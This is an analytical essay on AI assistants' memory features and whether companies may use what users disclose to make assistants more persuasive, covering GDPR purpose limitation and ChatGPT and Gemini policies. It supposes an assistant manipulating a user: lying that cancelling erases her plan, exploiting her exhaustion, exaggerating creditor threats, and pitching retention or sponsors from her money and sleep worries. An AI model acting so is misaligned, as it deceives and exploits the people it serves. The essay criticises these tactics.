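# Using what people tell an AI assistant to make it more persuasive: purpose limits in law and in engineering

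## The question and the terms it needs

AI assistants are conversational programs, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, that answer questions and carry out tasks. Many keep information about each user between conversations. To get better help, people describe their work, connect an email account, mention an illness or record their voice. The company can also use this information to make its assistant more persuasive, by choosing the argument, tone or moment most likely to move a particular person. Whether it may do that with information people gave to get help is partly a question of law and partly one of engineering.

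### One user and four uses

Marta, an invented user, records a voice sample so that the assistant on her kitchen speaker can tell her from the rest of the household. The company uses the sample to compute a voiceprint, a measurement of a voice that can identify the person speaking. The recording of her speech is separate from the voiceprint, and the company may or may not keep it. Over the following months, Marta asks the assistant for help with a budget and mentions that she owes money on two credit cards. One night she adds that she has been sleeping badly.

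Her case is ordinary. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, studied the ChatGPT histories of 80 regular users, who had requested their records under European data protection law and donated them. The histories contained 2,050 stored notes, and 35% of participants had notes that included health information. Of all the notes, 52% recorded something about the person's state of mind, most often a wish or a goal. One of these recorded that the user relied heavily on ChatGPT's advice because doctors were hard to reach and money was short. Users had explicitly asked for only 4% of the notes, and ChatGPT had saved the rest unprompted. The researchers counted requests by searching for words such as "remember" and "store", so they may have missed some that users phrased differently, though hardly enough to close a gap that large.

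Once the company holds Marta's data, it can put them to many later uses. Four of them are enough to bring out the disagreement.

1. The assistant explains things in a style that suits her. It sets out compound interest in short steps, with household sums, because she lost the thread of longer answers.
2. The assistant coaches her towards a goal she set. She has said that she wants to clear the cards by next summer, and when she asks about a holiday it brings up the repayment plan.
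3. The assistant persuades her to keep her subscription. When she moves to cancel, it picks the reason for staying that best fits her worry about money.
4. The assistant persuades her to buy a sponsor's product. A mattress maker pays the company, and the assistant recommends the mattress on a morning after she has complained of a bad night.

The same data serve all four. Marta wants to understand interest and get rid of the debt, but she has not said that she wants to remain a subscriber or own a new mattress, though she might benefit from either. When she speaks instead of typing, the application uses her voiceprint to determine whose notes to fetch.

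Companies have commercial reasons to use personal data to sell subscriptions and sponsors' products. In *It's (Getting) Personal*, a brief for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group, Sampson and Bogen (2025) expected companies to explore paid recommendations and referral fees on purchases that an assistant makes. They also doubted that charging users directly would remove the incentive to draw on personal data. A company funded by subscriptions must still attract and keep customers, and detailed knowledge of each customer helps with both.

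### How an assistant remembers

The application built around the language model stores what Marta tells the assistant. The model itself, the component that produces the assistant's text, does not change when she tells it something, because training fixed its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, before she opened the application. *We need to talk about chatbot privacy*, published by the IAPP, the professional association for privacy staff, points out that the model retains nothing of an exchange once it has produced an answer.

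In *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat*, Loomba and Leong (2026) distinguish three things that people often lump together: what a model learned in training, what it has available during the current exchange, and what the application retains for later. What is available during the exchange depends on the context window, the amount of text a model can process at once. Within a single conversation, the exchange seems continuous to Marta because the application sends the earlier messages, or a summary of them, to the model with each new one.

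To keep continuity between conversations, an assistant needs memory, which here means information it stores outside the model and feeds back into later conversations. When Marta writes about the two credit cards in March, for example, the application might save a short note that she has card debt and wants to repay it by summer. When she opens a new conversation in June and asks for help planning her week, the application would search its stored notes for any that are relevant. It can do this by comparing embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, so that a note can match a question without sharing a word with it. It would then place the matching notes in the context window next to her question, and the model would write a plan that leaves room for the repayment. Engineers call this lookup retrieval, and it works equally well on a connected account, such as a folder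 of documents or a purchase history.

Some systems go further and build a user model. They use other AI models to condense a person's behaviour into a profile that accompanies each prompt. Sampson and Bogen note that this profile can be a long string of numbers, which makes it hard to establish which characteristics it captures, let alone show them to the user.

The store also holds inferences, which are things the system concludes about a user that the user did not say. In an example from Dash and colleagues, someone asked for bands like Nirvana, and the system stored a note that the user likes Nirvana. They had a language model rate how well each note followed from the person's full history. It found that 77% of the notes repeated or paraphrased what the person had written, 14% were logical inferences, and 9% had weak support or none. A guess about Nirvana does little harm, but if the application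 concluded from Marta's late-night messages that she was anxious and suggestible, it would keep that note in the same store and use it in the same way to shape later answers.

A company can also gather conversations from many users and train the model further on them, which, unlike storing notes, changes the model's parameters. While a stored note affects what the assistant tells Marta, training affects what the model tells everyone who uses it afterwards. A company could in principle use training to make a model generally more persuasive without holding any notes about the person it is talking to. If someone wants data removed, staff can search and edit the notes the application stores, as Loomba and Leong observe, but no one can open a trained model and delete an entry.

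An assistant can use the same stored note in different ways, depending on its instructions. *PersistBench* (2026), a study of when language models should set long-term memories aside, includes two sets of instructions for handling the same kind of stored memories. Under the restrictive set, the model must ignore all memories unless it cannot answer correctly without them, and must never mention health, relationships or finances. Under the permissive set, it must work stored details into every response and use the person's beliefs and values to frame answers "in ways that resonate with them". A company can switch from one set to the other by editing a paragraph of text, without getting any new data from Marta, and she might not notice the change.

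Many users understand this only vaguely. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, interviewed 18 people in China, most of them students. Some believed that memory lasts only as long as the chat window. Others thought memory meant training, and one of these worried that the company was feeding past conversations into the model from the start. Several feared that a profile built from their chats would lead to targeted advertising or scams. Eighteen interviews cannot show how common each belief is. But such beliefs are a problem for any argument that rests on what users expected, because a person who thinks the assistant forgets at the end of the chat has formed no expectation about how that chat might be used in a sales pitch three months later.

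### Purpose limitation

Purpose limitation is the rule that an organisation that collects personal data for a stated purpose may not use them for an incompatible one. In law, further processing means using data for a purpose other than the one they were collected for. All four of Marta's cases might count as further processing, or none might, depending on how one describes her purpose in speaking to the assistant.

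The idea developed alongside government computer files. In 1973 a committee advising the US Department of Health, Education and Welfare proposed that people should have a way to stop record-keepers who obtained information for one purpose from using it for another without consent (OECD, *The Evolving Privacy Landscape*, 2011). The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, produced the first internationally agreed version in its *Guidelines Governing the Protection of Privacy and Transborder Flows of Personal Data* (1980). Paragraph 9 calls on organisations to specify their purposes no later than when they collect the data, and to limit later use to those purposes or to others "not incompatible" with them. Paragraph 10 allows exceptions where the person consents or the law authorises the use.

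The guidelines were a recommendation, but a treaty followed within months. In Article 5(b) of its *Convention for the Protection of Individuals with regard to Automatic Processing* (1981), usually known as Convention 108, the Council of Europe applied the same incompatibility test to stored personal data, and the states that joined agreed to write it into their own law. The European Union adopted the principle in a 1995 directive and kept it in the *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR. Article 5(1)(b) of the GDPR requires organisations to collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and not to process them further in ways incompatible with those purposes. It makes an allowance for archives, research and statistics.

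The double negative in "not incompatible" is deliberate, because a new use may differ from the original one and still be lawful. The Article 29 Data Protection Working Party's *Opinion 03/2013 on purpose limitation* (2013), written by the EU's advisory body on data protection under the 1995 directive, explains that an organisation must first specify its purpose and then keep later uses compatible with it. This is meant to prevent what the opinion calls "mission creep" while leaving some room for uses that nobody foresaw. Article 6(4) of the GDPR, the compatibility test, lists the factors for judging whether a new use is compatible. An organisation also needs a legal ground for its processing, such as consent or a contract, and in the Working Party's reading, meeting one of these requirements does not satisfy the other.

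How broadly the company words its purpose therefore matters a great deal. If it asked for the voice sample "to recognise who is speaking", then using it to choose a sales pitch is plainly a different purpose. If it asked for everything "to personalise your experience", it can argue that all four uses serve that purpose. The Working Party held that a purpose must be definite enough to mark the limits of the processing, and that regulators should judge compliance by the purpose an organisation actually pursues, whatever it has announced. Sampson and Bogen would define purposes more narrowly still. They give the example of someone who tells a chatbot about a health condition to learn about treatments, and who may not want that fact to influence advertising or even answers on unrelated subjects. By that standard, Marta could object if her poor sleep affected the assistant's film recommendations,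 even though no one was selling her anything.

Purpose limitation is different from secrecy, which concerns who can see the data. The Working Party noted that purpose limitation still applies to publicly available personal data. A company can also breach the rule without showing the data to anyone. The assistant can use its knowledge that Marta sleeps badly to choose which morning to recommend the mattress, and the mattress maker that pays for the recommendation never needs to learn about her sleep.

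Security is also a separate duty, with its own provisions in paragraph 11 of the OECD guidelines, Article 7 of Convention 108 and Article 5(1)(f) of the GDPR. Those provisions deal chiefly with loss, damage and unauthorised access. Suppose the company encrypts Marta's notes, keeps every intruder out and sells nothing to third parties. These measures serve security and secrecy well, but they do not settle whether the company may use the note about her debts to talk her out of cancelling.

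### Personalisation, persuasion and manipulation

Personalisation means changing an assistant's output according to what the company knows about the user. The Future of Privacy Forum's *"Personality vs. Personalization" in AI Systems* similarly defines it as features that adapt to a person's preferences, behaviour, history or context. Neither definition mentions influence. An assistant that helps Marta understand compound interest through short explanations, because she prefers them, is personalising its output without steering her towards any particular choice.

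Persuasion is an attempt to get someone to believe or do something. It doesn't require personal data, as a billboard shows. Persuasive personalisation is personalisation that makes the user more likely to adopt a belief or take an action the system is steering towards. The coaching, subscription pitch and mattress examples all fit this definition. The explanation can become persuasive too. If the assistant describes a debt consolidation loan in terms of the independence it knows Marta values, it comes close to recommending the loan.

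Manipulation is influence that works by deception, by bypassing a person's judgement or by exploiting a weakness. This definition depends on the means used, so influence can be manipulative whoever benefits. When Marta moves to cancel, the assistant might tell her, accurately, that she opened the budget planner twenty times last month. That is persuasion drawn from her data, and an honest friend could have made the same point. If it tells her falsely that cancelling will wipe out her repayment plan, it deceives her. If it holds back the renewal offer until she is awake and worn out at three in the morning, it exploits a weakness without saying anything false. Coaching can also be manipulative. If the assistant exaggerated what creditors can do to her in order to frighten her into saving, it would be manipulating her even though saving is her own goal.

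Ireri (2025), in *What We Risk When AI Systems Remember*, argues that memory improves personalisation, that personalisation increases persuasive power, and that the line between usefulness and manipulation then becomes "perilously thin". The second of these claims is an empirical one about how much personal data add to persuasion, and Ireri offers no test for finding the line. The essay also makes an argument that does not depend on experiments. In ordinary life, different people know different parts of us, which limits how much any one of them can influence us. Marta's bank knows about her debts and her sister knows about her sleep, but the assistant knows about both and also has her voice.

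### Three views

*How Personalization Drives Consumer Choice and Autonomy* (2026), from the Washington technology policy think tank ITIF, describes two rival views of personalisation, as a "surveillance machine" that extracts data to influence people and as a "digital concierge" that saves them time and finds what suits them. ITIF grants that each view has some merit. There are three main positions on the narrower question of persuasion.

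One view is that tailored persuasion is part of the service, because an assistant with information about a user cannot give that user useful advice without influencing what they do.

Another is that persuasion is a separate purpose, so a company that received data to help someone needs that person's specific permission before using the data to persuade.

The remaining view is that the law should limit the persuasion rather than the data, because manipulation does harm whether or not it uses anything the user disclosed.

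## What current assistants keep about users and what they say it is for

### ChatGPT

OpenAI launched memory in ChatGPT in April 2024 as a list of notes called saved memories. According to *Dreaming*, OpenAI's account of how the feature developed, the system wrote these notes only during a conversation and relied on strong cues, such as a user asking it to remember a trip in July. It lost whatever it did not write down, and its notes went out of date.

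In April 2025 OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on past chats as well as its list of saved notes. A background process that OpenAI calls dreaming goes through a user's chat history and selects what to carry forward. For about a year dreaming supplemented the saved notes. In June 2026 OpenAI rebuilt memory around it, first for paying users in the United States. OpenAI planned to extend the new system to free users within weeks, after reducing the computing needed to serve them to about a fifth of what it had been.

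ChatGPT's new memory resembles a file on a person more than a list of facts. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* describes a prose profile, with categories such as work, hobbies and travel, that the system derives from conversations and updates without a prompt. After a trip, it changes "going to Singapore" to "went to Singapore". Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives the results of OpenAI's own tests, in which factual recall rose from 67.9% in 2025 to 82.8% in 2026, and adherence to users' preferences from 55.3% to 71.3%. OpenAI designed these tests to measure usefulness, such as whether a vegetarian gets vegetarian recipes, and they don't measure whether better recall also makes the assistant more persuasive.

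According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, memory can draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions (standing directions the user writes), uploaded files and content from connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the user's plan and region. If Marta connected her Gmail account to find a lost invoice, a reminder from her card issuer could later influence an answer about holidays.

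Marta can read and edit a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about her, or ask ChatGPT directly. A list of sources may also appear under an answer, showing which chat, note or email contributed to it. OpenAI warns that the summary leaves things out and that the list may not show every factor behind a response. Another control, "Don't mention this again", makes ChatGPT less likely to bring up a subject but does not delete the chat or email it came from. That might spare Marta reminders about her debts, but an assistant can tailor its advice to someone in debt without mentioning the debt.

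Deleting information takes several steps because it is stored in several places. Deleting a chat may not delete a saved memory made from it, and deleting the memory leaves the chat. To remove the note about her credit cards, Marta would have to delete both, then check the summary, her archived chats, her files and her connected apps. If she disconnected Gmail, ChatGPT would lose access to her inbox but keep the conversations that had already used it. OpenAI may also keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days, for safety and debugging.

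Turning memory off does not delete past chats, so if Marta turned it back on, ChatGPT could build new memories from them. Even with memory off, OpenAI may make limited use of context for safety in rare, high-risk situations. A separate setting controls training. While it is on, OpenAI may train its models on the chats and memories in a personal account.

The help page lists a default only for healthcare and regulated business workspaces, where the newer memory is initially off. A temporary chat creates no memories, but it can use existing ones if the user allows it.

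### Gemini

Google divides the same work between two features with different defaults. The first, Memory, lets Gemini refer to a user's earlier chats and generate what Google calls personalised insights from them. It is on by default in the UK, according to Google's *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK*, and in Europe generally, according to The Decoder's *Google rolls out Gemini memory in Europe*. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) warns that with Memory on, Gemini may use sensitive information from chats to personalise the experience. It suggests a temporary chat for anything the user does not want Gemini to remember.

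The second feature, Personal Intelligence, connects Gemini to the rest of a person's Google account. Google lists the sources as Workspace (which includes Gmail, Calendar and Drive), Google Photos, saved data from Search, Maps and Shopping, and YouTube history. Fortune (2026) reported in January that this one is off by default. Google says in *Bringing the power of Personal Intelligence to more people* that it does not train models directly on a user's Gmail inbox or photo library, although it does train on "limited info".

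In Europe, Gemini uses a person's email to personalise answers only if she opts in, but uses her chats unless she opts out. The weaker protection for chats seems hard to justify, given how often people tell assistants about their health and money.

Users can also import what another assistant knows about them. According to Google's *Make the switch*, Gemini supplies a prompt that the user pastes into the other assistant. That assistant writes a summary of her preferences, which she copies back into Gemini. She can also upload her whole chat history as a file. Under Google's notice, imported chats count as information the user has provided to Gemini. If Marta imported her ChatGPT history, Google's purposes would apply to everything she had told OpenAI for help with a budget.

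Google added a memory summary in November 2026, which lets people see, edit and delete what Gemini remembers. The feature is officially for adults in the US with a paid AI plan, but Keverenge reported that it also worked on a free account outside the US (*Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary*, 2026). Google deletes Gemini activity after 18 months unless the user chooses 3 months, 36 months or no limit. If the user turns off the Keep activity setting, Google holds new chats for 72 hours.

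Human reviewers read some Gemini chats to help improve Google's services. Google keeps those chats for up to three years, disconnected from the user's account, even if she deletes her activity. Disconnecting an app does not remove what Gemini has already saved from it. If she deletes an email in Gmail, Gemini's answers may take days to reflect the change.

Google has separate rules for speech. It relies on consent for Voice Match, the feature that recognises who is speaking. By default, it does not use audio recordings from Gemini to improve its services, but it does use transcripts of spoken conversations for that purpose while Keep activity is on. The words and the sound of a single sentence Marta speaks could therefore fall under different settings.

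### What ChatGPT saved about 80 people

These descriptions come from the companies, but the donated histories that Dash and colleagues studied show what ChatGPT had stored. The researchers recruited 80 participants through Prolific, a paid research website, and required each to have at least 100 conversations and 90 days of active use. About a third lived in the United States and most of the others in Europe. The files recorded every time ChatGPT used its internal memory tool, so the researchers could match each note to the message that led to it. All 2,050 notes came from 65 of the participants.

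ChatGPT saved 96% of the notes without being asked to. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that saved memories depend on strong cues, unless a strong cue can be something much weaker than an instruction.

The researchers had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, label each note using the GDPR's definitions. It found personal data in 28% of notes and special-category data in 7%. Article 9 of the GDPR protects special-category data, such as information about health or politics, more strictly than other personal data. More than half of the participants had at least one note containing special-category data. The labels are rough, since on a sample of 100 notes, two researchers agreed with each other 88% of the time but with the model only 74% of the time.

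The 28% figure probably understates the share of notes that are legally personal data. Article 4(1) of the GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. A note in Marta's account that she prefers short answers relates to her, even if it doesn't contain her name. The figure is better read as the share of notes that the model classified as containing personal information.

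In January 2026 OpenAI still said in its documentation that it had trained ChatGPT not to remember sensitive information unless the user asked. But about 140 of the 2,050 notes (7%) contained special-category data, and the researchers found only 84 explicit requests to remember information of any kind. If their counts are even roughly right, ChatGPT saved dozens of sensitive notes that nobody had requested. By October the help page had a plainer warning that sensitive information can appear in memory if the user shares it.

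The model was more reliable at identifying psychological content, meaning references to a person's state of mind, and agreed with the researchers 93% of the time. Such content appeared in 52% of notes. Of these notes, 73% recorded a desire and 16% an intention, while only 14% recorded an emotion. Dash and colleagues suggest this is because an advertising platform can work with broad categories of interest, but an assistant that talks to someone for months needs to know what that person is trying to do. A record of someone's goals helps an assistant give useful advice, and it would also help a salesperson decide how to open a pitch.

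The study was limited to a small group of paid volunteers who all used one product. More importantly, its data cover only the notes that ChatGPT's memory tool wrote to the saved list, not what dreaming derived from chat history. OpenAI rebuilt memory around dreaming in June 2026, so the 96% figure describes an older mechanism.

One of the study's experiments bears on the newer system, dreaming. The researchers trained open-weight models to imitate ChatGPT's note-taking, then used them to estimate what would happen if the system drew memories from every prompt. The share of notes with personal data rose from 28% to between 32% and 35%, and the share with psychological content rose from 52% to between 55% and 59%, so wider collection in this test did not dilute the personal material with trivia. The imitation was imperfect, and dreaming may select memories differently.

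Dash and colleagues also built a tool that rewords prompts to make them less personal. It would turn "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" into a general question about strategies for quitting. The researchers tested it on about 36 prompts and judged that roughly nine in ten reworded versions still got a useful answer. This works when the answer doesn't depend on who is asking, but Marta cannot get a repayment plan without disclosing what she owes.

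### The purposes OpenAI states in Europe

OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2024), dated 4 November, listed five purposes for using personal data: providing the service, improving it and doing research, communicating with users, preventing misuse, and meeting legal obligations and protecting people's rights. The list did not include personalisation or advertising. If OpenAI was remembering details about European users then, it had to treat this as part of providing or improving the service.

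OpenAI later made personalisation a separate purpose in the policy. PPC Land (2026), a trade publication on online advertising, compared three versions and found the new purpose in the one dated 6 February 2026, so the change came between November 2024 and that date. The 4 June 2026 version of OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) describes the purpose as personalising and customising "your experience across our Services". Its examples include remembering details between conversations, following an instruction such as "I like concise answers", and suggesting topics based on earlier chats.

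OpenAI claims three legal grounds for personalisation. It relies on its contract with the user for things like following custom instructions, on legitimate interests for a better experience, such as suggesting topics, and on legal obligation for age-appropriate settings. Legitimate interests requires no consent, but the company's interest must be weighed against the person's. OpenAI gives memory as an example of personalisation but does not specify which ground supports it. The ground matters to Marta because the right to object that OpenAI describes applies to processing based on legitimate interests and to direct marketing. If OpenAI based memory on its contract with her, she could still switch it off, but she would have no equivalent right to object.

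The June version still did not list advertising as a purpose, although OpenAI had been showing ads in the United States since February. OpenAI added that purpose when it revised its *Europe privacy policy* (2026) on 24 August. The table lists the four uses in the August version that come closest to persuasion, with the legal grounds OpenAI claims for them, though a regulator might not accept every ground.

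| Use | Information OpenAI lists for it | Legal ground claimed |
|---|---|---|
| Personalising the experience | Chats and uploaded content, account, usage, device and location data | Contract, legitimate interests, legal obligation |
| Personalised ads | Past and current chats, ads the user has viewed or interacted with, information from advertisers, account and device data | Consent |
| Generic ads | Current chat, location, time of day, device type | Legitimate interests |
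| Communicating with users and promoting OpenAI's own services | Account, usage and device data, messages sent to the company, but not the content of chats | Contract, consent, legitimate interests |

Persuasion does not appear in any of the three texts or in Google's list of purposes for Gemini, which includes personalising and customising its services. Google gives consent as its legal basis for Memory, but legitimate interests as its basis for using past conversations to make answers more relevant, which sounds like much the same activity. Google also launched Memory in Europe switched on by default, and it is doubtful whether a setting that starts on can record anyone's consent.

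OpenAI's categories cover some of Marta's four cases more clearly than others. Explaining compound interest in short steps is personalisation as the company describes it, and coaching her towards her own goal probably is too. Promoting the sponsor's mattress falls under advertising.

It is harder to tell which stated purpose would cover the subscription pitch. OpenAI lists usage data among the information it may use to promote its services, so it could point out that Marta opened the budget planner twenty times last month. It does not list the content of chats for that purpose, so to choose a pitch that plays on what she said about money, OpenAI would have to call the pitch personalisation or go beyond its own policy. The word "experience" is broad enough that a company could try calling the pitch personalisation.

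### Choosing an ad and changing an answer

A company can use personal data to decide which ad appears next to an answer, or to change the answer itself. OpenAI says it does only the first. Its help page *Ads in ChatGPT* states that "Ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers." According to the page, ads run on separate systems from the chat model, advertisers cannot shape or rank responses, and by default the model cannot see which ads a user is shown. Labeled ads appear under responses, and OpenAI is also testing ads during image generation. Advertisers receive total views and clicks, but not chats or memories.

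On this account, a mattress maker could pay for a labelled ad below the assistant's answer to Marta, but not for a recommendation in the answer itself. The ad may still persuade her, especially if her past chats helped to select it. But she can see that it is an ad and discount it, which would be much harder if the assistant made the recommendation in its own voice.

OpenAI announced on 18 August, in *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026), that ads would reach 31 European countries the following week, on the Free and Go plans only. Users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland got only generic ads at first. OpenAI chooses these partly from the current chat, but not from earlier chats or memory. If users have personalised ads switched on, OpenAI can also use earlier chats and memory to select ads. A separate setting lets them exclude both. OpenAI also offers a version of the free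 plan without ads, with fewer messages and no access to some tools.

OpenAI does not place ads near sensitive topics. It gives personal health, mental health and politics as examples, but not debt. Marta's complaint about a bad night might be enough to keep the mattress ad away from that conversation. The rule concerns where an ad appears, and OpenAI does not explain on the help page whether a remembered sleep problem could help select an ad the following week, under a chat about bedroom furniture.

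The promise about answers is OpenAI's description of its own system, and it covers only advertisers. It does not cover what the assistant might tell Marta in OpenAI's own interest, such as when she tries to cancel. The closest commitment is OpenAI's statement that it does not optimise for time spent. Answers can also affect which ads appear, since OpenAI says it may use personalised responses to select personalised ads. If the assistant mentions something it remembers about Marta, that reply can help determine which ad appears below it.

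Google's rules on using personal data for ads differ by product. In its Gemini notice, Google states that it does not use Gemini chats to show ads and promises to tell users clearly if this changes. In October 2026, however, it changed its privacy policy to let insights from connected Gmail, Photos and Drive accounts shape the ads in AI Mode, the conversational version of its search engine (Osmundson, 2026, *Google Privacy Update Lets Connected Apps Shape AI Mode Ads*). The change applies to people who have enabled Personal Intelligence (Sattelberg, 2026, *Google will target ads based on Gmail, Photos data*). Google had offered that connection as a way to get more helpful answers, but an inbox that someone connected in the spring to find old travel bookings could, by the autumn, also inform advertising.

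Google may also bring ads to the Gemini app. Horne (2026), in *Google Gemini job listing details plans for ads based on chat context*, reported on 7 December that Google DeepMind was hiring an engineering director to develop them. The listing described using several messages in a chat to match users with ads. Google has not launched such ads and may never do so, but the listing shows that the company is preparing for a use that its current notice rules out.

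## The view that tailored persuasion is part of the service

OpenAI and Google present memory as a form of help. For example, OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024) describes a kindergarten teacher who prefers 50-minute lessons with follow-up activities and gets lesson plans in that form without asking again. By June 2026 OpenAI was calling memory central to "knowing you, helping you, and doing more for you". Woodward (2026) made the same case for Google in *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, writing that the best assistants "know you and help you".

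These announcements contain most of an argument for persuasion, though none was written to defend it. People choose an assistant that knows them because generic answers leave them with much of the work. Advice helps only if the person acts on it, and people are more likely to act on advice that fits their circumstances. Teachers, coaches and doctors try to change what people do, and people go to them for that reason. So when Marta describes her debts to get help with them, she has already accepted some influence over how she handles them. If that is right, tailored persuasion falls within the purpose for which she gave the data, and the company might even argue that its contract with her covers it.

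### Advice that fits the person

In an example from OpenAI's June announcement, a user asks what to buy so that the flash sets itself automatically with "my underwater photography setup". Without memory, ChatGPT gives a general checklist of flashes, triggers and cables, and the user has to work out which ones are compatible. With memory of the user's camera, waterproof housing and two makes of flash, it recommends a specific trigger, gives the product code, and advises against a rival converter for one of the flashes.

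The second answer steers the photographer towards a purchase, and it is clearly the better one. If a rule stopped the assistant from using what it knew to influence the purchase, the photographer would get only the checklist. This is a problem for anyone who wants to allow personalised information but forbid personalised persuasion, because a good recommendation both informs and persuades.

ITIF defends this kind of steering with an idea it calls practical autonomy, drawing on Herbert Simon's argument that abundant information makes attention scarce. On this account, people gain agency from tools that help them act, and more options help little if people cannot sort through them. Marta could in theory compare dozens of ways to refinance her cards, but an assistant that narrows them to two leaves her better able to choose, provided it picked the two for her benefit.

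ITIF adds that users can ignore a recommendation, as a driver can ignore a suggested route. But users seem to follow recommendations often. ITIF reports that, according to Netflix in 2016, recommendations drove more than 80% of what people watched. ITIF treats this as a sign of how much time personalisation saves, but it also shows how much influence the company choosing the recommendations can have.

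*The Trust Constraint on Personalized AI*, a brief from the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a US research group, makes the boldest claims about benefits. ICLE wants policymakers to treat personalisation as "presumptively permitted as a core service feature", arguing that a model with no information about a user's work can do little of it well. It cites an estimate from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis that workers are 33% more productive in each hour they use generative AI. The estimate covers generative AI as a whole, so it does not show how much of the gain comes from personalisation. ICLE also expects context to make assistants safer. An assistant that can distinguish a nurse asking about dangerous doses from someone who asks after writing about despair for weeks should refuse less often and miss fewer people in danger.

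It is harder to establish whether users want all this. Woodward describes the option to connect Google apps as a response to "a top user request". ITIF notes that people tell pollsters they worry about data collection but keep adopting personalised services, and even pay for them. It also argues that fears about new technology tend to fade. Critics once warned that shops' loyalty cards would expose people's private lives, and activists called the radio tags in products "spy chips", yet shoppers took the discounts and the tags ended up in toll passes and hotel keys. But shoppers can see and weigh a loyalty card's discount, whereas Marta may not know that an assistant has chosen the argument most likely to persuade her.

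ICLE also favours personalisation, but it explains the gap between opinion and behaviour differently. It cites a survey in which 82% of respondents rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, although nearly half had discussed health topics with ChatGPT. It believes people disclose so much because the conversation feels confidential, like one with a doctor or lawyer, and they assume that similar rules apply. This seems the better explanation, and it fits the interviews by Zhang and colleagues, in which some people believed that memory ended with the chat. If it is right, Marta's willingness to mention her debts is poor evidence that she accepts every later use of that information.

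### Controls, permissions and competition

Providers also argue that users can set the limits themselves. OpenAI's first memory announcement repeatedly uses the phrase "You're in control". Google lets people correct Gemini, ask what information it drew on, or regenerate an answer without personalisation. This last option would be a useful check on persuasion, because Marta could compare the tailored advice with the plain version, but she would first have to suspect that something was wrong.

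Corrections do not always work. Venkatachary (2026) acknowledges in *Building Personal Intelligence*, Google's technical account of the feature, that Gemini may still suggest a steakhouse a week after a user says she doesn't usually eat steak. More fundamentally, most of these controls govern what information the assistant has, while Marta might be concerned about how it uses that information. If she deletes the note about her debts to avoid a sales pitch, she also loses the help with repayment.

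The obvious remedy is to ask Marta's permission for each use. ITIF objects that constant prompts make a tool slow and tiresome, which reduces people's practical autonomy. If the assistant asked every time it drew on Marta's budget, she would soon be pressing "yes" without reading. But this objection concerns repeated requests for routine personalisation, and it applies much less to a single question about a distinct use, such as advertising. ChatGPT, for example, is still usable with a separate setting for using past chats and memory in ads.

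ITIF's other practical argument is about competition. It lists purpose limits among the GDPR requirements that burden start-ups most, since a large firm can spread its legal costs over far more customers. It cites research that found less venture capital going to young European technology firms after the GDPR took effect. Some of its other evidence is less direct. To show that large platforms gain an advantage from their own customer data, it cites a study of App Tracking Transparency, a rule Apple imposed on apps on its devices. It also gives Apple Intelligence as an example of an AI service that reached Europe late, but the news report it cites attributes that delay to competition law.

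Loose limits can also favour large firms. Woodward calls it "a key differentiator" that Google already has the personal data Gemini needs. A rule against using old data for new purposes would barely affect a start-up, which has no archive of old emails and photos, but Google has much to gain from being free to reuse its own. ITIF's proposal to let people take their profiles from one service to another would help the start-up more than loose limits would.

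### Explaining and coaching

The argument is strongest when the assistant explains compound interest to Marta in short steps, because she asked to understand it and the tailoring helps her do so. This case fits ITIF's description of the purpose of personalisation as "using information to fulfill user requests more effectively".

When such help goes wrong, the cause is usually clumsiness. Google uses the term "tunnel vision" for Gemini's fault of relying too heavily on one interest, as when someone who likes coffee shops asks for a trip to Australia and gets an itinerary built around coffee shops. Similarly, Marta might find that every answer about money came back to her credit cards. She would be annoyed, but the company would have good reason to fix the problem because it gains nothing from annoying her.

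Coaching is persuasion that the user has asked for. Marta said she wanted to pay off her cards by next summer, probably knowing that some weeks she would rather not think about it. When she asks about a holiday and the assistant brings up the repayment plan, it does what she might ask of a friend. Health support can work the same way. Someone who wants to stop smoking may want the assistant to argue back when he says that one cigarette won't matter, and to remind him of his reasons for quitting. Those who hold that persuasion always needs separate permission must explain what else he should have to agree to.

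This kind of permission covers only the goal the user set. Marta told the assistant about her poor sleep but did not ask for help with it. If the assistant began urging her to go to bed whenever she wrote after midnight, the advice might be sound, but it would serve a goal she had not set. Goals also go out of date. Venkatachary warns that Gemini can miss major changes in a person's life and might suggest an anniversary dinner with a partner the user has left. If Marta decided after a hard year that the holiday mattered more than the deadline, an assistant that kept urging her to follow the old plan would no longer be helping her do what she wanted. Supporters of this view can accept both limits with little change to their argument, because it rests on what the user asked for.

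### The subscription

When Marta tries to cancel, the company's interest and hers can conflict. One reply is that this seldom happens, because a subscription business does well only if customers find the product worth paying for. OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) describes the company's long-term focus in these terms. If Marta relies on the budget planner and has forgotten that it comes with the paid plan, a reminder helps both her and the company. But an assistant that worked only for its user would also tell some subscribers that they hardly used the service and should cancel. A company has a reason not to build such an assistant, because it would lose subscription revenue.

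OpenAI has a firmer reply in its Model Spec, the public document that sets out how it intends its models to behave. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the company commits itself to optimising responses for the user's benefit "and not revenue or non-beneficial time-on-site". Taken literally, this rules out a reply that plays on Marta's worry about money to keep her paying. ITIF likewise offers Uber as a company that can restrain itself, since Uber has promised not to base prices on personal characteristics or a phone's battery level. These promises may protect users, but they are promises not to make the subscription pitch or anything like it, so they do not defend it as part of the service.

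OpenAI acknowledges that its released models do not yet fully follow the Spec. The Spec also describes only the model, not memory and the other product features around it, so it might not cover a cancellation screen written by a marketing team.

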